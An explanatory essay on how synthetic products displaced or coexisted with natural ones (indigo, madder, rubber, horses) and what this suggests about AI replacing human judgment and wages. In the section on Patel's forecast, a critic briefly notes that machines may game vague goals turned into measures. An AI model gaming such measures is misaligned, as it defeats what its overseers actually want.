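# When synthetic products replace natural ones, and what this suggests about AI and human judgment

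## What counts as replacement, and what is meant by judgment

A synthetic substitute is a manufactured product sold to do the same job as a natural product, which is a material taken from plants, animals or the ground. Since the mid-nineteenth century manufacturers have made artificial dyes, rubbers, fibres, detergents and table fats, and some natural products have lost much more of their market than others. Synthetic indigo took nearly the whole market from plant indigo. Synthetic rubber took a large part of the rubber market, and tree rubber kept the rest. These cases entered the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026, because some writers had begun to treat human thinking as the natural product and AI as its synthetic substitute.

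Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, posted the essay *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) online on 22 February, written as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. The damage comes from a loop in which firms lay off office staff whose work AI can do and spend part of the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers buy less, sales weaken, and firms cut more staff to protect their margins. Citrini called the piece "a scenario, not a prediction", but share prices fell the week it came out, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) raised the possibility that a self-published work of fiction had, for the first time, helped to cause a market dip.

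The columnist Gautam Mukunda then compared the scenario with the history of materials in The Japan Times' *Rubber's history could be a window into AI's future*. As Mukunda summarised Citrini's reasoning, capital grows and natural resources have replacements, but only humans can think, and that scarcity gives them their economic value. If AI makes intelligence abundant, the value of human intelligence should plunge. Mukunda granted that such a future might arrive, but held that human choices, not the technology, would be responsible for it. He pointed to rubber and indigo as earlier cases of a synthetic product threatening a natural one. Those cases had opposite outcomes, and we can't tell which one AI resembles without knowing what the natural producers lost in each. The word "replacement" is too loose to describe those losses.

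### Share, volume and income

Most people who say that a synthetic product replaced a natural one mean that the natural product's share of use fell. Share of use is the fraction of all units bought that are natural. By a common-sense convention, full displacement means that this share has dropped below about 5% and that no large use of the natural product remains. Absolute volume, the number of tonnes that growers sell, can rise even as their share falls. If a market grows fourfold while the natural share falls from 100% to 40%, growers sell 60% more than before. The natural producer's price and income are separate measures, since growers can sell a steady tonnage and still get poorer.

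Natural rubber has survived as a product, but Bloomberg columnist Fickling (2025) described an industry dominated by smallholders who grow it to supplement a subsistence living. They do not replant old trees fast enough, and yields in Thailand have fallen about 27% since 2004. Fickling hoped that high prices would attract the capital the industry had lacked for generations. A tyre buyer could still see this as a successful case of coexistence, in which natural and synthetic rubber both keep large market shares for decades.

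For people who sell their judgment, the main loss from replacement is income. A society may want tree rubber to survive without caring much what growers earn, because the rubber and the grower are separate, but judgment is not separate from the person who sells it. Employment figures can fail to show the loss. In an essay by Citrini Research, a fictional senior product manager loses a job paying $180,000 a year, searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber at $45,000. A count of jobs would show one before and one after. In the same essay, a company cuts its spending on employees by 30%, from $100 million to $70 million, and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. People's share of the combined budget falls only from 95% to 78%, so the share alone would suggest that people and AI coexist comfortably.

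These numbers are made up, but the general pattern has a real precedent. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per head grew while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named Engels' pause. Engels' pause came up again in the argument over Citrini's essay, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. The trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal by Frank Flight, who argued that higher productivity lowers prices, raises real incomes and so supports spending. Flight also noted that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year in early 2026. His argument about spending is a good answer to the claim that total demand must collapse, but it doesn't establish who receives the income, and job postings don't measure pay.

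Income figures can also mislead. When a natural product shrinks to a niche, a small use in which buyers still prefer it and pay more, the few remaining suppliers may earn a lot. We can learn little from the average pay of today's portrait painters about all the people who would have painted portraits had nobody invented the camera. We therefore need to track total income, income per producer, and the number of people who have left the trade.

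### Spriggs's account of how substitutes get started

*An Economic Analysis of the Development of Substitutes with Some Illustrative Examples* (Spriggs, 1975) explains how the fortunes of a natural product and its substitute depend on each other, using little more than supply and demand curves. Spriggs, an agricultural economist at the University of Minnesota, wrote it half a century before the Citrini episode.

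Suppose a natural product has a possible substitute of equal quality, and growers can supply any given quantity more cheaply than factories can. At low prices only growers sell, but above a certain price factories can cover their costs and start to sell too. Adding the quantities both groups offer at each price gives a joint supply curve with a kink at the price where factories enter. The curve is the growers' own below the kink and flatter above it, because a small rise in price there brings out extra supply from both farms and factories. As long as demand crosses the curve below the kink, nobody makes the substitute. Spriggs considered three changes that move the market above the kink, and they affect growers quite differently.

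| What changes | Growers' share | Growers' volume | Price growers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for both products grows | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Natural supply shrinks, as in a crop failure | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| The synthetic becomes cheaper to make | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Growers lose share in every row, so a falling share is weak evidence of harm. They sell less at a lower price only when the synthetic itself gets cheaper. AI fits that bottom row best, because the change has been in the cost of machine work. A surge in demand for legal advice or software would add some of the top row's effect, and lawyers and programmers might then earn more despite losing share.

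In practice buyers usually think a new substitute inferior, and take it only at a discount. Spriggs therefore defined a critical price, the price of the natural product above which it pays to develop the substitute:

critical price = lowest average cost of making the substitute + quality discount

If a factory can make a synthetic for $8 a unit and buyers will accept it only at $2 less than the natural product, the critical price is $10. While the natural product sells for $9, a sensible investor would not invest in the synthetic.

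Suppose that a bad harvest lifts the natural price to $12. Investors now build plants, and their costs start to fall. Engineers learn from running the process, larger plants spread their overheads, and lenders worry less about a product that has found customers. Quality improves as well, so the discount narrows. Spriggs assumed that the fall in the critical price in each period is proportional to the gap between the two prices:

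fall in critical price = b × (natural price − critical price)

The coefficient b measures how strongly development responds to the gap. With b at 0.4, a $2 gap lowers the critical price by 80 cents in the first period. The gap is then $2.80, so the next fall would be larger, and if b never changed, the critical price would keep falling toward zero. Spriggs expected b to shrink as the easy improvements ran out. In a worked example with a natural price of $12, the critical price starts at $10 and settles at $7.80.

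A temporary shortage can therefore start a lasting substitution. When harvests recover and the natural product's price goes back to $9, the factories stay open, even though nobody would have built them at that price. A deeper fall, to $7, would stop development, but the engineers would keep what they had learned, so development could restart at a lower price in the next shortage. Spriggs compared the movement of the critical price to a ratchet.

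Rayon is the slowest example of the pattern. A silkworm epidemic cut French cocoon production by four fifths between 1853 and 1865. In 1855 the Swiss inventor Audemars took out the first patent for artificial silk, but his thread had no commercial value. Producing a saleable fibre took further development between 1880 and 1900, helped by strong American demand for silk and by the spinneret, a nozzle for extruding filament that makers of electric lamps already used. By 1900 rayon was selling in London at 12 shillings a pound, compared with 14 for silk.

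Spriggs used four histories to support the theory: rayon, synthetic rubber, detergents and margarine. All four products had succeeded, and Spriggs chose them because they seemed to have completed most of their development, so they cannot show how often a price spike fails to lead to replacement. The same paper also describes a less successful case. US cattle prices rose 22% in 1973, grocery stores began to sell ground beef blended with soy, and General Mills and Miles Laboratories expanded their research on imitation meat. In the first half of 1974, beef became cheaper, soybeans became more expensive, and local supermarkets dropped the blends. Spriggs thought beef's reprieve would be temporary. The ratchet had perhaps moved, but not far enough to keep the blends on the shelf at ordinary beef prices.

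For AI, the price of the natural product is what an employer pays for a person's work, and the cost of the substitute is largely the cost of computing. Flight's rebuttal contained a version of the critical price without the name. In the passage Lichtenberg quoted, Flight argued that firms will not substitute AI for people in tasks where an extra unit of computing costs more than an extra unit of labour, and expected rapid automation to push up the price of computing. Spriggs had listed rising input costs among the things that can stop a substitute, so this constraint is real. However, it works against the learning and scale effects that drive the ratchet, and a limit that holds at one month's computing prices can disappear when those prices fall or when the same computing does more work.

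### How readily buyers switch

Equal quality is a convenient assumption for drawing supply curves and a poor description of most markets. Some buyers switch at the first sign of a lower price and others barely respond. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), and the simplest rule takes it to be constant:

N/S = k × (price of N / price of S)^(−σ)

N is the quantity of the natural product that people buy, S is the quantity of the synthetic, and k is a constant that reflects tastes. If the synthetic's relative price falls tenfold, the price ratio in the brackets rises tenfold, and N/S is multiplied by 10 to the power −σ. Because spending is quantity times price, the ratio of spending on the natural product to spending on the synthetic is multiplied by 10 to the power 1 − σ.

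In an example of how this affects growers, buyers first purchase 100 units of each product at $1 a unit. The synthetic's price then falls to 10 cents, while the natural product's price stays at $1 and buyers' total spending stays at $200.

| σ | Quantity ratio N/S, times old level | Spending ratio, times old level | Natural units sold (100 before) | Natural share of units (50% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
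| 0.5 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 152 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 18 | 1% |

At a σ of 0.5, the natural product loses half its share, but growers sell 52% more and, at an unchanged price, their revenue also rises 52%. Buyers save enough on the synthetic to spend more on the natural product, which it does not replace well. At a σ of 2, the same cut in the synthetic's price ruins the growers, and the natural share ends far below the 5% line. Economists often call two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Flight suggested that AI would probably complement office workers, as Microsoft Office did, which amounts to claiming that σ is low for most of what they do.

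When two products are perfect substitutes, σ is infinite and everyone buys whichever is cheaper. Some growers can still keep selling if their costs are low enough, which is why the natural product keeps part of the market in Spriggs's diagrams. It loses the whole market when the synthetic becomes cheaper than the most efficient grower's product.

A single σ for a whole product can mislead, because buyers want different things from the product in different uses. Synthetic detergents captured the American household market for laundry and dishwashing after the Second World War, but bathroom soap kept its market. Spriggs suggested that when people wash their skin, they care more about softness than cleaning power. Human judgment also has many uses, and one occupation may involve several of them. The constant-σ rule also assumes that buyers respond the same way to every halving of the price, but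 their response may change once a synthetic becomes good enough for jobs it could not do before.

### Prediction and value-setting

In everyday use, judgment means weighing a case and reaching a decision that no fixed rule settles. *Prediction Machines* (2018), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, divides such decisions into two parts. The first is prediction, which means using data to estimate an unknown fact, whether or not it lies in the future. The second is deciding which outcomes matter and how much, and the book uses "judgment" only for this part. "Value-setting" is a clearer name for it, since most people would say that a doctor who recognises a rare disease has shown good judgment, while the book would call that a good prediction.

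A loan decision shows the two parts at work. A bank considers lending $10,000 for a year at 10% interest. If the borrower repays, the bank gains $1,000. If the borrower defaults, the bank loses $6,000 after recovering what it can. Lending pays on average when the chance of default, p, satisfies

(1 − p) × $1,000 > p × $6,000

which means a p below one in seven, or about 14%. An applicant with an estimated 10% chance of default gets the loan, and the bank expects to make $300.

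Better prediction changes p. If a new model splits the applicants who all looked like 10% risks into two equal groups, with risks of 2% and 18%, the bank can lend to the safer group and refuse the other, and its expected gain per applicant rises from $300 to $430. But the model's output doesn't determine whether $1,000 and $6,000 are the right amounts to compare. If the bank's directors decide that a default also does the borrower $4,000 of harm and that the bank ought to count it, the cut-off drops to about 9%, and they refuse the applicant with the 10% risk. If they leave out the harm but think it worth $500 to give a first-time borrower a start, the cut-off rises to 20%, and they lend to the same applicant at the same predicted risk.

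Every loan decision needs both prediction and value-setting, and no amount of prediction makes up for not knowing what the bank wants. In the terms of the previous tables, σ between the two is low, so a fall in the price of prediction should make value-setting more valuable. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb drew that conclusion, and many hopeful forecasts about human work rest on it. But value-setting may not employ many people, because a board can choose its cut-off once and apply it to a million applications, whereas loan officers used to make the trade-off case by case. A model trained on thousands of past approvals can also estimate what the directors would have wanted, which turns part of value-setting into prediction. One of the main disagreements between writers who use the history of materials to think about AI is how much of value-setting can become prediction.

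Some people expect machines to replace human judgment in nearly every use, as synthetic dyes replaced plant dyes, once machines do the same job better and at a fraction of the cost. Others expect people to keep a large share of the work, as natural rubber kept a large share of its market, because people have qualities that machines lack. A third group thinks that machines may match those qualities, but that many buyers will still pay extra for a decision because a person made it. Sceptics answer that dyes and rubber are a poor guide to human work, since a job combines many tasks and workers, unlike materials, can learn new ones.

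## The case that AI will replace human judgment as synthetic dyes replaced plant dyes

People who expect machines to take over nearly all human judgment begin with what the buyer wants. A dyer in 1900 wanted blue cloth, and a bank today wants loans that borrowers repay. Once a new product does the same job for less money and varies less from batch to batch, competitors who switch to it can undercut a buyer who stays with the old one. The old product does not have to get worse for this to happen. Plant indigo lost its market while its growers were working hard to improve it.

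Applying this to judgment requires assuming that AI will make decisions at least as good as people's in almost everything employers now pay for, including much of value-setting, and do so more cheaply. The history of dyes can't establish either assumption, but it is evidence about whether a substitute that is as good and cheaper will fully displace the original.

### Madder

Madder root yields a red dye whose colour comes from a substance called alizarin. By 1868 world exports of madder had reached about £3.5 million a year. Chemists had been trying to make alizarin since about 1830, but Travis (2007), in *150th Anniversary of Mauve and Coal-Tar Dyes*, explains that they failed because they started from the wrong chemical, naphthalene. Carl Graebe and Carl Liebermann, two young assistants in Berlin, broke alizarin down and found that its parent compound was anthracene, another component of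 coal tar. They soon made alizarin in the laboratory, but their method used bromine, which was too expensive for factory production. Heinrich Caro at the German firm BASF and William Perkin in London each found a cheaper route, and they filed for patents one day apart in June 1869.

Production began within months. Perkin's firm alone came to make more than 400 tonnes a year, at less than half the price of the natural product, according to the Open University. Britain imported about £1 million of madder a year in the ten years before the discovery, but only £24,000 a year ten years after it, according to Phillip's *The Romance of Modern Chemistry* (1912). Some of that 98% drop must reflect cheaper madder, but even if the price had halved, the quantity would have fallen to about 5% of its old level. About two months before the patents expired, a lecturer quoted in HackerNoon's *The Alizarine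 Industry* said the effect of the synthesis was "to throw madder out of cultivation".

Not every madder grower was prospering in 1868. *Technology in decline* (Travis, Hornix and colleagues, 1992) describes how the Dutch industry began to stagnate after 1820, because French factories processed the root by industrial methods while Dutch producers kept to craft methods. Ottoman exports had also dropped by more than half since the mid-1850s. But those losses mostly moved business from one group of madder producers to another, while synthetic alizarin ended the trade for all of them.

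The role of price is less settled. Engel's *Coloring Markets* used British and German price and trade data to test the usual account, in which science made artificial dyes cheap and they quickly replaced plant dyes. Engel found that, across dyes as a whole, artificial dyes rose later and more slowly than that. They competed at first with premium natural dyes, entered the mass market only in the 1880s, and even then had no significant cost advantage over the cheap bulk dyes. Engel credits their success more to their makers outmanoeuvring traditional producers and merchants. Perkin and BASF had agreed early on to share marketing and technical information, and Caro, who had trained as a cotton printer, was good at after-sales service. Madder fits the usual account better than most dyes do. Still, if Engel is right, a substitute can win without being much cheaper, and an AI service that is easy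 to order and adjust might displace a professional before it is much cheaper than one.

### Indigo

Indigo took chemists longer than alizarin. Adolf Baeyer, whose assistants had synthesized alizarin, established indigo's structure in 1883, and in 1890 Carl Heumann in Zurich showed how to make the dye from benzene and naphthalene, both readily available from coal tar. According to BASF, the effort took 17 years of research and 18 million gold marks, more than the company's share capital at the time. BASF began selling "Indigo Pure BASF" in 1897.

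Its competitors were European planters in India, by then mostly in Bihar. Their workers soaked indigo leaves in a vat until they fermented, beat the liquid in a second vat so that air turned it blue, then boiled the sediment, dried it and cut it into cakes. *Plantation science* (Kumar, 2007) cites a leading planter's claim that the industry had £4.5 million of capital. The industry was not backward, since the important factories already used steam to pump water and turn the beating wheels, and the visiting agricultural chemist John Augustus Voelcker had admired the care with which planters tilled the soil.

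The planters had to bring their price down, but they could not easily cut wages because the peasants were already restive. They asked for tariff protection in Britain, which stood by free trade and refused. So they turned to research, with some government support, and tried to grow more leaf per acre, extract more colour from each leaf and remove more of the impurities. They hired a chemist, Christopher Rawson, and later bacteriologists and plant breeders. Meanwhile the German makers kept lowering their own costs, so the price the planters had to match kept falling. Most planters stopped paying directly for experiments in 1903, and Kumar, in *Science for the Market*, notes that a significant scientific report of 1908 made no impression on the business.

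By 1914 natural indigo had about 4% of the world market, just low enough to count as full displacement by convention. World output of the plant dye had fallen from roughly 19,000 tonnes in 1897 to about 1,000. That decline took 17 years, as long as BASF had needed to develop synthetic indigo.

Then the First World War cut Britain and its allies off from German dye. Prices jumped, and Indian growers expanded their planting several times over by 1916–17. But in 1916 the British firm Levinstein took over a synthetic indigo works that the German company Hoechst had built at Ellesmere Port in England. After the war synthetic supplies returned from several countries, and Indian planting shrank again, permanently. Spriggs's ratchet did not work in the growers' favour during the shortage, because their costs did not fall the way a new factory's do.

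Some planters passed part of the loss on to their tenants by charging them for release from the duty to grow indigo. These charges were a grievance behind Mohandas Gandhi's 1917 campaign in the Champaran district of Bihar.

### Why an identical molecule left so little refuge

Rawson had seen the danger early. In a 1901 report to the planters, quoted in Kumar's *Plantation Indigo and Synthetic Indigo*, he called the many artificial blues that coal-tar firms had sold before "inferior imitations". But the new product was indigotin itself, the molecule that makes plant indigo blue.

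The planters replied that indigotin was not indigo. Their dye also contained indirubin, which gave a red sheen, along with gums, resins and minerals, and they held that the combination made it superior. One planter, Keith MacDonald, wrote that calling indigotin indigo was like calling albumen an egg. The position was defensible, since dyers disagreed about what made a good dye, and Kumar notes that for some time it was unclear whether a given sum spent on the synthetic coloured as much cloth as the same sum spent on natural indigo. But most dyers bought indigo for its indigotin, and the amount varied between plantation cakes while the factory product was uniform. The loss in quality was therefore small, and for buyers who valued consistency the synthetic may have been better.

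Some uses of rubber need properties that only natural rubber has, but dyers could use synthetic indigotin on both wool and cotton. The plant dye no longer had an advantage in any large use. People who wore the cloth usually couldn't tell which dye was in it.

The later history of blue dye shows how completely plant indigo lost to the synthetic. In 1901 a BASF chemist discovered the first of the indanthrene dyes, which resisted light and washing better than indigo and increasingly replaced synthetic indigo. Indigo came back in the mid-1960s with blue jeans. It sits near the surface of the cotton and wears away, and buyers liked the faded look. Plant indigo fades in the same way, but denim mills bought the synthetic. Today plant indigo is used mainly by craft dyers and a few makers of expensive denim.

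Prediction is the part of judgment most like indigotin. An estimate that an applicant has a 10% chance of default is the same whether a loan officer or a model produced it, and if the model's estimates are more accurate, the bank has no use for the officer's. Decisions about which risks a bank should take are harder to compare in this way, so people who hold the replacement view have to argue that buyers will also treat a model's decisions and a person's as the same product.

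### Horses

A substitute does not have to copy the original closely. Tractors replaced horses on farms even though the two are very different. US agricultural statistics give these approximate numbers of horses and mules on farms.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1910 | 24 million |
| 1920 | 26 million |
| 1930 | 19 million |
| 1940 | 14 million |
| 1950 | 8 million |
| 1960 | 3 million |

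Steam railways took over long-distance haulage in the nineteenth century, but they also created work for horses carting goods to and from stations, and the horse population grew. It shrank once the internal combustion engine could do the carting and ploughing too.

The economist Wassily Leontief wrote in 1983 that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that the role of humans as the most important factor of production would diminish as the role of horses had. This claim was about work that follows rules, so anyone who applies the comparison to judgment today is making a bolder claim.

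Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made that bolder claim in the essay *Horses* (December 2025). Jones wrote that engines improved steadily for about two centuries, and for most of that time horses were unaffected. Once engines became as good as horses at the work that remained, they quickly replaced them. Jones saw the same pattern in chess, where computers went from losing to grandmasters to beating them within about a decade. Jones also saw it at work, where Anthropic's model Claude largely took over one of Jones's own tasks, answering new colleagues' technical questions, within months.

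Jones wrote that 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The farm counts suggest a slower decline, of about 60% over those two decades and nearly 90% from 1920 to 1960. The decline was gradual partly because a farmer who had bought a tractor could keep a working horse until it grew old and not breed another. Employers who could replace human judgment with AI have less reason to wait than those farmers did.

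### Restrepo's model of wages

The economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what wages would look like if the replacement view were right about what machines can do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from two premises. The first is that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. The second is that computing power keeps growing without limit. For each kind of work,

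work done = human labour + computing used / α

where α is the amount of computing needed to replicate one unit of a person's work. The first premise amounts to saying that α is finite for everything. Restrepo applied this even to therapy and nursing. If patients value a human touch, a machine may need far more computing to make up for lacking it, and α is high, but enough computing always closes the gap.

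Restrepo then divided work into two kinds. The economy cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, such as food, energy, science, national security and decision-making, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while everything else grows. Examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and, more surprisingly, the work of judges. By this division, a company's investment decisions are bottleneck work, but a court's rulings may not be.

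Machines end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. The theory of comparative advantage suggests that people and machines would each specialise in what they do relatively best, but that division wouldn't last if only people did some essential task. Computing keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so the output of that task would limit everything else, and shifting some computing to it would increase total output. The only exception is supplementary work, because a fixed supply of it doesn't limit other output.

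Once machines do some of every essential task, a worker's contribution is worth the computing it saves. Suppose a unit of computing adds $2 to output wherever firms use it, and replicating an hour of an analyst's work takes 30 units. No employer will then pay the analyst more than $60 an hour. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 10 units, the ceiling falls to $20. People doing supplementary work that nobody has automated face the same kind of ceiling. They earn less than it, because firms would automate their work if they earned more. In essential work, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between people and computing has become infinite, whatever it was before.

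Labour's share of income follows from simple addition. If every bottleneck is automated and no work is supplementary, then

labour's share = human work in computing units / (machine computing + human work in computing units)

Suppose all human work amounts to 100 units, and each unit of work, whether by people or machines, produces $2 of output. If machines also supply 100 units, total output is $400 and workers receive $200, or half. If machines supply 9,900 units, output is $20,000 and workers still receive $200, which is now 1%. As machines supply more, the workers' share approaches zero, although nobody's pay has fallen.

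Restrepo also argued that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce in the old way and do better. Workers would then fare better than horses did, but the argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AGI would also need land and energy, just as horses needed pasture, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo thought that AGI would help expand the supply of such inputs, and that the total of wages and returns to land would rise in any case, which is less comforting to workers who own no land.

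How soon this would matter depends on how fast computing grows. Restrepo estimated the capacity of today's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of each person at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, which gives a total of roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ for eight billion people. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match that total in 13 to 23 years, and labour would then still receive half of all income. This would happen sooner if machines could do a job with much less computing than a brain uses, but the wage ceiling for that job would also be lower.

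Fortune (2026) took the paper to mean that most human work will escape automation because it isn't important enough to replace. Restrepo wrote that much of it "may never be automated", and the people doing it would still have their pay capped. The replacement view's greater weakness is its first premise, that α is finite for all work. The other views dispute this premise, and Restrepo assumed it to see what follows. The paper also leaves open when the premise would come true.

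### Patel's forecast

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match or beat the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel had spent much of the previous year and a half arguing that AI models lacked basic learning abilities, and earlier in 2026 would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

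AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI was proving theorems without showing that it could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepted the point but replied that a model had solved the prize problem without those abilities, and argued that AI research depends on them even less. Laboratories want to know which training method gives a better model, they can measure the answer, and they can make much progress by persistently trying ideas from neighbouring fields.

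Patel also had evidence that the process had begun. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

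None of this is direct evidence about judgment, and Patel didn't present it as such. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) conceded that AIs were still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't do the work of Patel's video editor. The forecast depends on AI first getting very good at AI research, where results are measurable, and on that research then producing systems that learn other work as people do. A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that much of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that a machine won't game. Patel answered that general measures exist, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and that past advances had spread well beyond their first use. The transformer, the design behind current language models, began as a method for translation.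 Patel's reply is fair about learning ability but weaker for decisions whose quality nobody can measure even afterwards, and value-setting includes many of those.

Other researchers expect a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Even that wait would be shorter than the time BASF spent on indigo.

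### Whether people can change occupation

The most common objection to the comparison with horses is that people, unlike horses, can learn new kinds of work. Displaced farm workers became mechanics, and their grandchildren became programmers. After two centuries of mechanisation, most adults who want jobs still have them.

People who expect AI to replace human judgment accept this history but say it depended on there being work that machines couldn't do. Horses also moved to new work, from long-distance haulage to pulling carts to and from railway stations, and this helped them until engines took over that work too. Land in Bihar that had grown indigo was switched to sugar cane and other crops, but only because no factory was making those crops more cheaply.

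Restrepo's model includes this movement between tasks. When machines take over one task, workers move to another that their skill covers. If computing is the scarce input, firms first automate the tasks that need the least of it. Workers gradually move to the tasks that need the most, and their pay dips and recovers along the way. If better algorithms are the scarce input, each breakthrough automates a task all at once, and pay can jump up or down. In both cases, workers eventually reach the last task that their skill covers. Once machines can do that one too, workers have no other task to move to, and their pay settles at the computing cost of replacing them. A worker who retrained for an entirely different skill would face the same kind of limit on pay.

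The objection therefore depends on whether new kinds of valuable work will keep appearing faster than machines can learn them. In the past, people had a long head start in a new occupation because someone had to design a machine to do it. A general system that could learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person would remove most of that head start. Patel expects such systems by 2030, but the objection holds unless and until they arrive.

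Unlike horses, people also own property and vote. They could own shares in the machines or tax the owners. Restrepo suggested either a universal income or treating computing as a public resource and distributing its returns. Such measures could protect people's living standards without restoring demand for their work. "Today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse," Restrepo wrote, and in a world with AGI it would not.

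## The case that human judgment will last alongside AI as natural rubber did

Chemists have been able to make synthetic rubber for more than a century, yet the world now uses far more tree rubber than it did before they started. People who expect human judgment to last alongside AI rely on this precedent. They can accept that machines will take over most of the decisions people now make, because they think a substitute can replace a product in most of its uses and leave the original indispensable in the rest. If those uses grow fast enough, demand for the original rises.

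A natural product lasts alongside a synthetic substitute only if it has some quality that buyers need and the substitute lacks. Plant indigo had no such quality in any large use, but natural rubber had several, which chemists can trace to its molecules.

### Why tyres still need tree rubber

Natural rubber consists of long chains of isoprene, a five-carbon molecule. The tree's enzymes join almost every unit to the next in the same geometric arrangement, called cis-1,4, so the chains are very regular. The most common synthetic rubber in tyres, styrene-butadiene rubber, has chains made of two different molecules in random order.

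When natural rubber stretches to several times its length, its chains line up and pack into small crystals, which melt when the rubber relaxes. Chemists call this strain-induced crystallisation, and it only happens if the chains are regular. The crystals stiffen the rubber where the strain is greatest. In a damaged tyre, that is at the tip of a cut, so the cut grows slowly.

Crystallisation also helps before curing, the stage at which manufacturers heat rubber with sulphur to link its chains permanently. An uncured tyre is a soft assembly of rubber strips and cords that has to hold its shape until it reaches the mould. Natural rubber is unusually strong in this state, a property called green strength. Natural rubber also stays cooler in use than styrene-butadiene rubber. Each turn of a wheel flattens part of the tyre and lets it spring back, and natural rubber loses less energy as heat in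 the process.

These properties became more valuable when radial tyres replaced the older bias-ply design, in which the cords cross at an angle. In a radial tyre, the cords run straight across from edge to edge, under a stiff belt. The builder usually makes the casing as a cylinder and then expands it into a ring before adding the belt, so the uncured rubber has to stretch a long way without tearing or letting the cords drift.

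Heat matters most in thick tyres under heavy loads. A car tyre sheds heat easily, while a truck tyre traps it for hours, and an aircraft tyre has to take a sudden heavy load on landing. Manufacturers make aircraft tyres almost entirely from natural rubber. By weight, a typical American truck tyre is about 34% natural rubber and 11% synthetic, while a car tyre is about 19% natural and 24% synthetic.

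### The near copy that did not take over

In the mid-1950s American companies found catalysts that could join isoprene units mostly in the cis-1,4 arrangement found in natural rubber, and by the early 1960s factories were selling synthetic polyisoprene. This was the closest that synthetic rubber came to copying the natural product, as synthetic indigo had copied natural indigo. Depending on the catalyst, roughly 90% to 98% of the units were in the cis-1,4 arrangement, compared with nearly 100% in tree rubber.

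The misplaced units interrupt the chains and slow crystallisation. Tree rubber also contains small amounts of protein and fatty substances, and many chemists think these tie chain ends together and account for some of its green strength. Indigo planters had made a similar claim for the gums and resins in their dye, but most dyers found they didn't need them. Tyre makers had more reason to care about small differences, because a weak casing can fail on the road.

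Synthetic polyisoprene was also expensive, because isoprene generally costs more to make than butadiene, the main ingredient of the ordinary synthetics. It therefore struggled to undercut tree rubber. In Spriggs's terms, its production cost stayed high and the quality discount never quite disappeared, which kept the critical price above what growers usually charged. Factories still sell polyisoprene for medical goods and other uses where purity matters, but it did not replace tree rubber in heavy tyres.

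This suggests that even if an AI system reproduces most of what an expert does, it doesn't necessarily follow that it will replace the expert, because buyers may be paying for what it doesn't reproduce. But natural rubber also survived because it was cheap, an advantage that surgeons and judges don't have.

### How natural rubber regained market share

The United States built its large synthetic rubber industry after Japanese conquests in 1942 cut its natural rubber supply by more than 90%, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Flexibility and Failure* recounts. By about 1960 natural and synthetic rubber had similar shares of world use, and synthetics were still gaining. In 1975 Spriggs wrote that synthetics could apparently match or exceed natural rubber in every quality, and that they completely dominated the car tyre market.

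A few years later, Fortune's *Natural rubber has a future after all* put the synthetic share at two-thirds but argued that natural rubber would survive, partly because it made radial tyres easier to manufacture and improved their quality. Many experts had recently expected synthetics to replace it completely, since they resisted chemicals better and their prices were steadier. The article predicted that natural rubber's share would not recover and might fall slightly further. Growers would benefit from rising total demand, and their sales might double by the early 1990s.

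Sales of natural rubber grew more slowly than forecast and took until about 2000 to double, but the forecast for its market share proved too low. In 2019 the world used about 14 million tonnes of natural rubber and 15.2 million tonnes of synthetic, a 48% share for natural rubber. Its use has since reached roughly 15 million tonnes a year.

Oil prices and radial tyres could both have caused the recovery, and the rule for the elasticity of substitution (σ) helps to separate their effects. Factories make synthetic rubber from oil products, so expensive oil changes its price relative to that of natural rubber. Radial tyres change k, the constant that reflects buyers' tastes, because tyre makers want more natural rubber at any given relative price.

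Higher oil prices helped growers' market share less than might be expected. Anderson (1981), in *The Market for Guayule Rubber*, found that synthetic rubber prices set a band within which natural rubber prices tend to move. Synthetic prices depended on raw material costs, technical change and the scale of production. When oil became more expensive, the whole band rose, so growers got some of the benefit as a higher price. To the extent that the natural price followed the synthetic one, buyers had less reason to switch to natural rubber.

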